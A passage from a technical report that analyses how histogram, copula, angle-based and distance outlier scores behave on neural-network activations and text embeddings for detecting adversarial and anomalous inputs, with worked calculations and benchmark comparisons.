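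Angiulli shuffled the values within each attribute separately, which preserves every marginal distribution but destroys the dependence between attributes, raising the intrinsic dimension to the number of attributes. Doing the same to held-out activation vectors shows how much dependence matters in a given layer. HBOS and COPOD use the same histograms and ranks for the real and shuffled vectors, so any difference in the spread of scores must come from dependence. If a one-tail COPOD sum has a standard deviation of 45 on shuffled vectors and 460 on real ones, the layer provides far less evidence than 2,048 independent units would.

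Standardizing can create a different problem for units that are almost always zero. One pixel in the MNIST data was non-zero in only one of 10,000 images. Dividing by the pixel's standard deviation gives that image a value of about 100. This value alone adds 10,000 to a squared distance that would average 698 over 698 standardized pixels. After standardization, the MNIST entry for average neighbour distance rose from 0.056 to 1.178. Much of the added variation may come from rare pixels, so the increase does not show that standardizing cures concentration. Distances and ABOD are both vulnerable to rare pixels like this one. COPOD uses ranks, so the same pixel can add at most 9.2 to its score.

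### Computing costs

Intrinsic dimension affects how well a score can separate inputs, but computing time depends on the number of units and the size of the reference set. The following estimates are for one new input, with 2,048 units and 10,000 reference vectors.

| Score | Work per new input | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| HBOS, ten bins per unit | 2,048 lookups | 20,480 bin heights, plus bin edges |
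| COPOD with sorted reference values | 29,000 comparisons | 20 million |
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean | 2 million multiplications | 2 million |
| Nearest-neighbour distance or L1-depth | 20 million multiplications | 20 million |
| FastABOD, 100 neighbours | 31 million multiplications | 20 million |
| ABOD with stored inner products | 20 million multiplications, plus a short calculation for each of 50 million pairs | 70 million |
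| ABOD, each pair from scratch | 100 billion multiplications | 20 million |

Storing inner products greatly reduces the effect of dimensionality on exact ABOD's running time. Kriegel and colleagues report that the number of dimensions hardly affected their running times, because their programs kept distances or inner products in memory. A detector can compute B · C once for every pair of reference vectors. For a new input A, it then needs only the 10,000 products A · B and can get the rest from the formula for the inner product of AB and AC. This requires storing about 50 million more numbers, or 400 megabytes in double precision.

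At an assumed 10 billion multiplications per second, nearest-neighbour distance takes about 2 milliseconds per input and ABOD from scratch takes about 10 seconds. Storing the inner products would reduce ABOD's time to some tens of milliseconds, which is feasible for a service with modest traffic. Doubling the reference set would quadruple the number of pairs of reference points. Kamalov and Leung chose ABOD as their benchmark for high-dimensional data but used it "very sparingly" because it requires so much computation.

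## Do network activations fit what the scores assume?

The calculations so far mostly used independent, normally distributed units. In real networks, many units are zero on most inputs, units are correlated, and inputs of the same class form clusters. Transformers can also have a few coordinates thousands of times larger than the rest. How far a layer departs from the assumptions depends on the network, so results from one architecture may not apply to another.

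### Units that are usually zero

Exact zeros come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU and its variants remain dominant in convolutional networks, the classic image classifiers, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). Language models now mostly use smoother functions such as SiLU and GELU. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that 94.8% of values were exactly zero after ReLU, but only 0.0002% after SiLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models without exact zeros still have many values that hardly matter.

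Newer image classifiers can also lack the zeros. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that ConvNeXt-Base and a vision transformer apply no ReLU in the layer before the output. Pooling also reduces the number of zeros, because a channel's average is zero only if every value in its grid is zero.

Where zeros are common, HBOS can give normal inputs high scores. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reference values fall in a unit's zero bin and 3 fall in another bin of the same width. A new value in the second bin adds ln(600/3) = 5.3 to the score. The unit may respond to only one class, though. If that class has 100 reference inputs and their values spread over 33 bins, each bin holds about 3, and nearly every normal member of the class gets the extra 5.3 from this unit. A class with 40 such units would score about 106 higher than a class with 20, so with a single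 threshold, most false alarms would come from the first class.

The opposite error is worse for detecting attacks. If an attack switches off a unit that should be active, the unit's value moves to the tallest bin and adds nothing to the score, so the input looks more normal than before. COPOD has the same problem when a unit has a long right tail, because under its skewness rule an activation of zero adds 0 to the score, while activations in the top tenth add 3.3 on average.

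Better bins only partly fix the mismatch between activations and histogram scores. *HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) builds one histogram per layer for each input and leaves out values near zero because they would overfill the first bin. Leaving them out in HBOS would discard the information about whether a unit is active.

Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, keep that information. They build a histogram for each unit, as HBOS does, but give the most common value its own bin and divide only the remaining values into ordinary bins. The separate bin also avoids a problem with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which sets the bin width to twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of the number of values. If more than three quarters of the values are zero, the interquartile range and the bin width are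 both zero. The single-value bin still has no width, so its density can't be calculated, and HBOS would have to use each bin's share of the inputs instead.

Akumu and colleagues use histograms to compute a p-value for each unit, which is the same as COPOD's right-tail share. If 600 of 1,000 values are zero, the usual formula gives every zero a p-value of 1. To account for the ties, they replace that single p-value with a range, here from about 0.4 to 1. On a small image classifier under attack, the histogram p-values were close to the exact ones, with an average gap of 0.04 between their cumulative distributions. Binning therefore lost little information in that test, but it doesn't distinguish a rare value from one that is normal for a small class.

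### Clusters, correlation and heavy tails

Activations form clusters by class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) took simple statistics of each channel, such as its maximum, from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A two-dimensional t-SNE map of these statistics showed compact clusters that matched the ten classes. Because t-SNE tends to exaggerate the gaps between clusters, the map is weak evidence of how far apart they are.

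*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives exact measurements for an extreme case called neural collapse. If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data, the activation vectors of each class in the last hidden layer shrink towards one point. The class means are then equally far from the overall mean. Measured from the overall mean, the angle between any two class means has cosine −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which gives 96.4 degrees for ten classes.

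Ten such points span only nine dimensions. If a layer has 512 units and its vectors lie near these points, the units must be strongly correlated, so HBOS and COPOD count the same few differences between classes many times.

Su and colleagues confirm that neural collapse occurs on training images but not on test images. A reference set of the classifier's training images would therefore be more tightly clustered than new normal inputs, making those inputs look unusual. The reference set should instead come from images the classifier did not train on.

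The clusters are often not normally distributed either. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined the last hidden layer of networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In two vision transformers, SwinV2 and DeiT3, the values had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the vector lengths varied far more than they would under one. The spread also differed between classes. The two networks scored 0.26 and 0.24 on a measure where 0 means that all classes have the same covariance. Another vision transformer, trained with a different recipe, scored 0.05 and came close to a normal distribution, so the training recipe matters as well as the architecture.

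Differences in the length of activation vectors can hide outliers. Müller and Hein found that inputs with short vectors had low Mahalanobis scores whether or not they were outliers. For instance, an image of a single colour activates the network so weakly that it can be scored as normal. Dividing every vector by its length before computing the distance largely solved this. Across 44 networks, the average share of natural outliers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The benefit is less certain for attacks, because vector length may itself help reveal them.

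### Very large coordinates in transformers

A common definition of a massive activation is a value above 100 that is more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports such values in 20 of 24 recent models. The largest value it lists for Qwen3-8B is 17,664, compared with a median of 3.14 in the same vector. In Gemma3-27B, the peak was close to 700,000. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size.

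*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these large values as confined to a single token position and largely unchanged across inputs, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found the same stability in Qwen3-4B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early blocks of the network. Later blocks add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the large values persist.

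A coordinate that never changes is harmless, since it cancels when ABOD subtracts one vector from another. But a very large coordinate can strongly affect distances even if it varies only slightly. If the value of 17,664 varies by 1%, it moves by 177. If the other 4,095 units of that layer each vary by 3.14, their combined movement is 201, so the one coordinate would have almost as much influence on distances and angles as all the others combined. Standardizing prevents this, but it gives meaningless fluctuations in a nearly constant coordinate as much weight as any other unit's variation.

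Averaging activations over the tokens of a text also makes the effect of a massive activation depend on the text's length. If only one token has the value of 17,664, the average is about 177 for a text of 100 tokens and 18 for one of 1,000, so HBOS and COPOD would flag texts of unusual length. Recording the activations at a single token avoids this, provided that token is not the one with the massive activation.

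Large coordinates can also make a layer look more correlated than it is, because one unit with a huge scale can make a single principal component explain most of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose values reach about 8,000. Models whose values grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B with a maximum of 30 to 40, need hundreds of components. The builder should therefore standardize the units before judging how many dimensions a layer has.

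### Do the natural axes mean anything?

HBOS and COPOD treat each unit separately, so their scores depend on the axes used to describe the activation vectors. Rotating the axes replaces every unit with a weighted sum of units, which changes all the histograms and ranks. ABOD depends only on inner products and lengths, which a rotation R leaves unchanged because ⟨R·AB, R·AC⟩ = ⟨AB, AC⟩. Its score therefore stays the same, provided the activations are not standardized again after the rotation.

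Rotation can reveal an outlier or hide one. It reveals the outlier in the correlated pair from the copula section, which becomes extreme on the axis that runs across the correlation. As an example of hiding one, suppose 512 independent units have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 10,000 reference inputs and ten bins per unit. An input with a value of 1.5 in one unit falls outside that unit's histogram. Under SPAD's counting rule, the unit adds about 6.9 more than usual, which is ten standard deviations of the whole sum, because flat histograms give all ordinary inputs nearly the same score. After a random rotation, every axis mixes all 512 units and its values are roughly normally distributed. The same input then raises the sum by only about 5.5, or half a standard deviation.

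The natural axes are worth keeping if each unit has its own range or function. ReLU gives each unit its own function because it acts on units separately, so rotating the activations before ReLU would change what the network computes. If a layer has no such function and feeds directly into a weight matrix W, the axes are arbitrary for the network's output, because rotating the activations by a matrix R and replacing W with W·Rᵀ leaves that output unchanged. HBOS may still rank the inputs differently after the rotation.

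Training can still single out certain axes in such a layer. Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts its step size for each weight separately. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work that replaced Adam with an algorithm chosen to avoid favouring any axes. The resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model lacked the usual massive activations. Some of what HBOS measures in a transformer's coordinates may therefore come from the training algorithm.

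### A separate reference set for each class

Using a separate reference set for each class fixes the problem of class-specific units. When activations are compared only with those of their own class, a value that is normal for that class no longer looks rare, and a zero from a unit that is usually active for that class no longer looks normal. ABOD also benefits, because a point between two clusters lies outside both.

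In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks*, Zheng and Hong (2018) fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the hidden activations of each class. Their detector, I-defender, flags an input if its activations are too unlikely for the predicted class. Against fast gradient sign method attacks made on a different network, it had an AUROC of 0.993 on handwritten digits and 0.985 on pictures of clothing.

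On CIFAR-10, I-defender scored between 0.79 and 0.88 against six attack settings, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the training images. Zheng and Hong call these scores AUCs, but each was measured at a single threshold, so they are hard to compare with an ordinary AUROC. A supervised detector scored 0.98 on the attack it had trained on and 0.49 on DeepFool. The experiments compare I-defender with other kinds of detector, so they don't show how much modelling each class separately contributed.

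The main risk is that the attack has already changed the predicted class, so the detector would compare the altered panda with gibbons, whose activations it may resemble. Su and colleagues observed almost exactly this in the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 classifiers, where attacked images "leap" to the cluster of the wrong class. When the researchers chose the wrong class in advance, the attacked images pointed on average in nearly the same direction as that class's normal images, but they were more spread out and the lengths of their class means varied. A score that uses distances could detect some of these differences, but dividing each vector by its length would remove part of the evidence.

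Attacked images may be easier to detect in earlier layers. In those layers, a simple classifier that assigned each attacked image to the nearest class mean still classified about 40% correctly, while the network classified almost none correctly. Many attacked images therefore remain near their true class there, and comparing them with the predicted class would reveal the mismatch. Comparing them with whichever class is nearest, as Lee and colleagues do with Mahalanobis distance, could miss it. But classes overlap more in early layers, so normal inputs also fit their own class less clearly.

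Splitting the reference set by class also leaves less data for each class. With 10,000 inputs and ten classes, each class has 1,000 inputs, and the largest possible COPOD term falls from 9.2 to 6.9. With 1,000 classes, each has ten inputs and the limit is 2.3, which is too coarse to detect anything rare. With 1,000 classes, 2,048 units and ten bins, HBOS would need 20 million bin heights, about as many numbers as storing all the reference vectors. Only ABOD needs less computation, because with ten classes each input is compared with a tenth of the reference vectors and so about a hundredth of the pairs.

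### Principal components and whitening

Whitening removes linear correlation. The builder subtracts the mean μ, projects the vector onto the principal components v₁, …, v_d and divides each result by its standard deviation:

z_k = v_kᵀ(a − μ) / √λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance along component k. The whitened values are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The sum of their squares is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

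If the data are normally distributed, HBOS on the whitened values gives almost the same ranking as that distance. The density of each value is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so each value adds about z²/2, as in the dilution examples. Adding up the components gives

HBOS = (z₁² + … + z_d²)/2,

or half the squared Mahalanobis distance. ABOD follows the same ranking, as it does for any normal data that look the same in every direction.

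COPOD comes close only if it uses the larger of the two tail terms for each component, as PyOD's version of ECOD does.

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | HBOS term | Larger tail term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.61 |

The published COPOD formula has another problem with principal components. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since v_k and −v_k describe the same axis, but flipping it swaps the left and right tails. This changes the left and right sums and can change the score, even though the data are the same.

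With finite histograms, HBOS also stops matching Mahalanobis distance for extreme values. With 10,000 reference inputs and bins 0.2 standard deviations wide, the tallest bin holds about 800 inputs. Under SPAD's rule, an empty bin adds ln 800 = 6.7 more than the tallest, which corresponds to a value 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. If an attack moves the vector by 2 along a component with a variance of 0.01, the shift is 20 standard deviations and adds 400 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. With 512 components, this raises the squared distance by 12.5 of its own standard deviations, but HBOS by only 0.4 of its own.

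If the data are close to normal, Mahalanobis distance is simpler and safer. HBOS on whitened values is more useful for the heavy-tailed networks that Müller and Hein describe, because its histograms follow the true shape of each tail. If the data form clusters, subtracting each class's mean before computing the covariance keeps differences between classes from dominating the components.

The same example shows why discarding low-variance directions is risky. A shift of 2 along a component with variance 100 adds only 0.04 to the squared distance, compared with 400 along the component with variance 0.01. Someone who keeps just enough components to explain 95% of the variance will probably drop the low-variance component and lose the signal. Normal inputs vary little in that direction, so even a small shift there is suspicious.

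But small variances are hard to estimate. Even if all 512 true variances are 1, random matrix theory predicts that estimates from 1,000 reference inputs will range from about 0.08 to 2.9. Along the component with the smallest estimate, the standard deviation of new normal inputs is 3.5 times what the estimate implies, which adds noise to the score. With 10,000 inputs, this factor falls to 1.3. Adding a small constant to every estimated variance reduces the noise but also weakens real signals in the same directions.

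Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022) report results consistent with this in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*. They tested a Mahalanobis detector without labelled attacks on a ResNet-18 whose last hidden layer has 512 units. Its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.55 with about 400 normal CIFAR-10 images, fewer than the number of units, and 0.83 to 0.89 with ten times as many.

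### Random projections

A random projection multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of random numbers, replacing d units with k weighted sums. It requires no covariance estimate and no knowledge of attacks. Each sum mixes many units, which smooths out the spikes at zero, but clusters can still appear as separate peaks.

Random projections weaken the signal in low-variance directions. Suppose there are 512 units with an average variance of 1, and the earlier attack shifts activations by 2 along a component with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shift is 20 standard deviations along that component, but in a typical random projection it shrinks to 2/√512, or about 0.09, while normal inputs vary by about 1. The attack becomes nearly invisible. Whitening the activations first would avoid this but requires estimating the covariance after all.

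Random subspace analysis, the method that Drenkow and colleagues propose, does not compute an outlier score in each projection but checks whether the projections agree. It works as follows:

1. Average the activation vectors of each class's normal images to get one prototype per class.
2. Draw several random matrices, and use each one to project the new vector and all the prototypes.
3. Record which class's prototype is nearest in each projection.
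4. Flag the input if too few projections agree on the most common class.

They justify using random projections with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that the projections roughly preserve distances if they keep enough dimensions. For eleven points (a new vector and ten prototypes), the version they cite guarantees nothing at the 16 dimensions they use, because the permitted error exceeds 100%. They note that projections often preserve distances better than the lemma guarantees, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

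With eight projections to 16 dimensions, the AUROC was between 0.915 and 0.975 across six attacks, three networks and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and house numbers). The table shows how the settings affected the AUROC for detecting projected gradient descent attacks on a ResNet-18.

| Dimensions | Projections | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
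| 32 | 8 | 0.959 | 0.916 |
| 128 | 8 | 0.918 | 0.779 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

Projections with more dimensions resemble the full vector more closely, so they agree with one another even on attacked images. Using more projections helps, perhaps partly because the score can then take more values. With eight projections, agreement can only be a multiple of one eighth, so there may be no threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate.

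Results were weaker on harder tests. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for the five attacks that use the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for three attacks and 0.52 for the fast gradient sign method. This is probably because the method detects inputs that lie between two prototypes, which is where an attack ends up if it barely crosses the boundary between classes, but not if it moves deep into the chosen class. The tests also left out normal images that the network misclassified, which probably lie between prototypes too and would have caused false alarms.

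### Selecting units

Dropping units reduces dilution if the attack affects the ones that remain. In the earlier example of 20 affected units among 2,048, the attack raised the squared distance by 0.9 standard deviations. Keeping 200 units that include all 20 would increase that effect to 3 standard deviations. A random 200 would include only about two of them, reducing the effect to 0.3. Selection therefore helps only if the builder knows something about where attacks act, and learning that from labelled attacks makes the detector supervised.

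Choosing units from normal data alone is safer but can still discard useful evidence. Keeping one unit from each correlated group stops HBOS and COPOD from counting the same variation repeatedly, but then no score can detect an attack that breaks only the relation within the group. Removing units that are zero on every reference input also loses evidence, because an attack that activates one of them would stand out strongly. Keeping these units does almost no harm, since each adds the same amount to every normal input's score.

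### Combining layers

Since no layer is best for every attack, a detector can score several and combine the results. Converting each layer's score to a p-value puts them on a common scale. For n held-out normal inputs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Fisher's method then adds up −2 ln p over the layers. COPOD's one-tail sum is half this statistic, computed over units instead of layers. The Bonferroni correction instead multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers. The table compares the combined p-values for two inputs scored at four layers.

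| p-values at the four layers | Fisher, if layers are independent | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.004 |

Fisher's method is better at detecting attacks that disturb every layer a little, while Bonferroni is better at detecting those that disturb one layer strongly. Fisher's formula assumes that the layers are independent, but each layer computes its values from earlier ones. If all four layers always gave the same p-value, the first input's true combined p-value would be 0.05, and Fisher's would be more than 20 times too small. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence. Fisher's sum also works if the builder sets its threshold using a second set of normal inputs instead of the formula.

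Simpler rules are common for natural outliers. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) averages each layer's highest similarity to a class prototype, and Mondal and Sundaramoorthi flag an input if any layer flags it. The second rule needs care because four independent layers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 18.5% of normal inputs.

Adding layers can also add noise. *Catalyst* (2026) found that the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 barely separated natural outliers from normal images, because both contain the same edges and textures. That result may not apply to attacks, since earlier layers often did better against DeepFool in Lee and colleagues' tests. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) uses the disagreement between layers directly, by comparing the similarity of features along the path through the network. On a ResNet-18, it correctly classified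 82.8% of inputs as normal or adversarial, with the threshold chosen to give the best result.

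## How do the scores rank on ordinary anomalies in embeddings?

An embedding is the vector that a pretrained network produces for an input, usually taken from its last hidden layer. Researchers have run HBOS, COPOD and ECOD on embeddings to find natural anomalies, such as spam among ordinary messages or articles on an unfamiliar topic. A detector of adversarial inputs would score similar vectors, but these anomalies do not come from attacks on the network.

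### ADBench

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets. Fourteen of the detectors learn without labels, including HBOS, COPOD and ECOD. Most of the datasets are ordinary tables, but the researchers made ten new ones from images and text. For images, they recorded the output of the last average pooling layer in ResNet18, an image classifier. For text, they recorded the vector that BERT, an early language model, produces at a marker that stands for the whole text. In each new dataset, they treated one class as normal and sampled anomalies from the other classes to make up 5% of the data.

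No unsupervised detector was statistically better than the rest across 47 tabular datasets and ten embedding datasets combined. The detectors could still rank clearly on the embedding datasets alone.

An experiment with artificial anomalies helps explain why no score was best overall. The local outlier factor did best on points that were unusual for their neighbourhood. Nearest-neighbour distance did best on points scattered across the whole data range and on "dependency anomalies", which keep the normal marginal distributions but lose the dependence between features. HBOS, COPOD and ECOD have little information for detecting dependency anomalies because they don't model dependence.

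Han and colleagues also copied the anomalies up to six times in both the training and the test data. With six copies, the AUROC of the detectors that use no labels fell by a median of 16.4%. This masking effect matters for the next benchmark, which leaves the anomalies in the data used to define what is normal.

### Text embeddings with anomalies in the reference data

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors from PyOD on six text datasets and eight embedding models. Anomalies made up about 3% to 5% of each dataset. The table shows AUROCs at default settings, averaged over six of the models: three from OpenAI, plus Llama-3.2-1B, stella and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their embeddings have 1,024 to 3,072 dimensions. The averages leave out BERT and MiniLM, which produce shorter embeddings.

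| Anomalies | HBOS | COPOD | ECOD | Nearest-neighbour distance | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.868 | 0.462 | 0.893 |
| Spam text messages | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.270 | 0.457 | 0.662 |
| False Covid-19 news | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.903 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| False political claims (LIAR2) | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.735 | 0.718 | 0.602 |
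| Hate speech | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.429 | 0.566 | 0.422 | 0.453 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.480 |
| Average | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.559 | 0.645 |

HBOS, COPOD and ECOD stay within 0.035 of one another on every dataset. COPOD shows no advantage over ECOD in these results, although Cao and colleagues write that it improves on ECOD by modelling the dependence between features. The lack of an advantage fits the formulas, since neither score has a term for dependence.

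Detection performance depends far more on the kind of anomaly than on which of these three scores is used. On stella embeddings, COPOD had an AUROC of 0.930 for spam emails and 0.302 for hate speech.

The three scores have a higher average only because of the spam text messages. Without that dataset, nearest-neighbour distance averages 0.714 and the three scores average between 0.650 and 0.658. Cao and colleagues rank the detectors on each dataset using the OpenAI embeddings, with nearest-neighbour distance near the top and COPOD lower. Their printed averages at default settings understate the performance of HBOS and COPOD, because Cao and colleagues divide the sum of six results by seven. For example, COPOD's average on one OpenAI model is printed as 0.613 instead of 0.716.

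Tuning barely improved HBOS. Using labels to choose the best of several settings raised its average by less than 0.005 for the three OpenAI models, Llama and stella.

### Text embeddings with a clean reference set

In *TEXT-ADBENCH*, Xiao and Fan (2026) fitted their detectors to normal texts only, which is closer to how a detector of adversarial inputs works. They used 12 datasets and 33 embeddings, which combine different language models with different ways of pooling a text's token vectors. Of the marginal scores, they included only ECOD. The table gives the AUROC averaged over embeddings.

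| Normal texts and anomalies | ECOD | Isolation forest | Nearest-neighbour distance | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, for-sale ads | 0.531 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.549 |
| Reuters business news, other topics | 0.714 | 0.808 | 0.853 | 0.807 |
| Positive IMDB reviews, negative ones | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.568 | 0.543 |
| Positive film sentences (SST2), negative ones | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.689 | 0.648 |
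| Text messages, spam | 0.599 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.774 |
| Emails of two Enron accounts, other senders | 0.619 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.813 |
| Psychology abstracts, other fields | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.561 | 0.621 |
| One DBpedia category, four others (five datasets) | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.906 | 0.928 |
| Average over 12 datasets | 0.631 | 0.680 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

ECOD did worse than the other three on all 12 datasets, and its average was the lowest of the ten detectors that used embeddings. Xiao and Fan did not test HBOS or COPOD, but both would probably have done poorly here too, because they followed ECOD closely in the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

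Both benchmarks include spam text messages, but ECOD and nearest-neighbour distance rank in opposite order on them. ECOD scored 0.728 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.270 when the reference data contained spam, compared with 0.599 and 0.746 when it was clean. The benchmarks also use different embeddings, so the clean reference set may not explain the whole change.

The choice of embedding mattered even more. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for spam text messages ranged from 0.403 with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, to 0.914 with a version of Llama-2. Using the vector at the end of the text usually worked better than averaging the vectors of all its tokens.

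In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also used clean reference sets, and tested ECOD on eight text datasets with two embedding models. With BERT, ECOD had an average AUROC of 0.592, compared with 0.689 for the local outlier factor and 0.561 for the isolation forest. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the averages were 0.692 for ECOD, 0.820 for the local outlier factor and 0.547 for the isolation forest.

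The OpenAI results for ECOD need checking, however. On Yelp reviews, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.598 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.864, which can't both be right. The second measure is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all detection rates. At an AUROC of 0.598, it is highest if 59.8% of the anomalies score above every normal text and the rest score below all of them. Since anomalies made up one sixth of the test texts, it would then be at most 0.598 + 0.402 × 1/6, or 0.665. The results for a dataset of emotional messages have the same kind of contradiction.

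ECOD's best result in this benchmark is also doubtful. Its AUROC of 0.737 at finding negative film reviews among positive ones was the highest of all 19 methods. Xiao and Fan tested ECOD on the same collection of reviews, using embeddings from the same OpenAI model and several others, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.481. The two papers prepared the texts differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap for a method with no settings to tune.

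### How a score can do worse than chance

A score can rank anomalies as more normal than normal inputs for two reasons, and a clean reference set removes only one of them.

The preventable cause is masking, in which anomalies make one another look normal. Cao and colleagues scored 144 spam messages together with 4,825 normal ones and observed that spam forms compact clusters in the embeddings. With k at 40 or less, a spam message's k nearest neighbours can all be other spam messages. It is then closer to them than ordinary messages are to one another, because ordinary messages vary more. This probably explains why nearest-neighbour distance scored only 0.170 on one OpenAI model.

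Masking weakens tail-based scores less. Even if all 144 spam messages lie beyond every normal message in one unit, their tail terms for that unit still average about 4.5, compared with 1 across all messages.

Masking therefore can't explain COPOD's AUROC of 0.302 on hate speech. An AUROC that low requires anomalies whose values on individual units are less extreme than those of normal inputs. HBOS had an AUROC of 0.336 on the same embeddings, which suggests that the hateful tweets tend to have common values, close to the peaks of the units' distributions.

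Even a slightly smaller spread on anomalies can push the AUROC of HBOS well below 0.5. Suppose there are 100 independent units, each normally distributed with the same mean on all inputs, but with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs and 0.95 on anomalies. With fine bins, the HBOS score is half the sum of squared deviations from the mean, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the score averages 50 on normal inputs (standard deviation 7.1) and 45.1 on anomalies (standard deviation 6.4), which gives an AUROC of about 0.30. A threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed would catch fewer than 1% of the anomalies, which is worse than flagging inputs at random. With 1,000 such units, the AUROC would fall to about 0.05.

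Anomalies can vary less than normal inputs if they share a subject while the normal inputs cover many. Cao and colleagues instead describe hateful tweets as scattered among normal ones, based on two-dimensional maps. But if the hateful tweets were spread like the normal ones, the AUROC would be about 0.5. Comparing each group's average distance from the mean would be a better test.

Chance is unlikely to explain the hate-speech result. With 124 anomalies, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so 0.302 is more than seven standard deviations below 0.5. The offensive-tweet dataset has only 21 anomalies, which raises the standard deviation to 0.064, so its averages between 0.44 and 0.50 are consistent with guessing.

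ECOD also did worse than chance with clean reference sets. On the film reviews, Xiao and Fan found that its AUROC was below 0.5 with every embedding, while nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.734 with the best one. Negative reviews therefore tended to have less extreme values than positive ones in individual units, even though it was possible to detect them by their distances to the reference vectors. Nearest-neighbour distance can also fail on clean data, as it did for spam text messages with BERT, where its AUROC was 0.334.

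Reversing the score would raise the hate speech result from 0.302 to 0.698 but lower the spam email result from 0.930 to 0.070. Without labelled anomalies, the builder can't know which direction is right. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would avoid this choice, but it would split the permitted false alarms between the two ends, which weakens detection at each.

### The missing results for ABOD

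None of these four benchmarks includes ABOD. The newer *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the image and text embeddings from ADBench, along with ImageNet photographs embedded with DINOv3, a recent vision model. It compares its own method with the local outlier factor, the isolation forest and LODA, among others, but not with HBOS, COPOD, ECOD or ABOD. Of the methods compared, LODA is the most similar to HBOS, because it builds histograms on random projections.

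The results for nearest-neighbour distance are only weak evidence of how well ABOD would perform. The two scores rank inputs similarly when the data form a single round cluster, but embeddings of several topics probably form several clusters, and ABOD can miss anomalies that lie between them.

### Why the results carry over only in part

An attacker starts from a normal input and changes it as little as possible, whereas natural anomalies are not optimised to resemble normal inputs. For example, a news article about sport differs from one about business in its subject, and language models learn to represent such differences.

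The reference sets also differ. In each DBpedia dataset, the normal texts come from a single category and the anomalies from others, so the reference set contains no articles from the anomalies' categories. An image classifier's reference set normally covers all its classes, including the one an attack imitates.

Some natural anomalies are disguised to fool something other than the network. One spam email shown by Cao and colleagues misspells drug names throughout, probably to get past keyword filters. Its embedding lies at the edge of their two-dimensional map, away from most of the data. An attacker who targets the network itself can compute how each change affects the activations and avoid changes that would make the input stand out this way.

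## How well do these scores detect adversarial inputs?

A limited search found no published test of HBOS, COPOD, ECOD or ABOD on the activations of an attacked network. The search did not cover specialised work on medical images, malware or network intrusion, so a test may exist there.

Researchers have tested some similar methods, though. One computes the same tail shares as COPOD but combines them differently, and several others measure distances between whole activation vectors. Most of these experiments tested image classifiers on small images. The papers usually report an AUROC but no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and attack strength varies, so results are rarely comparable across papers.

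### Subset scanning

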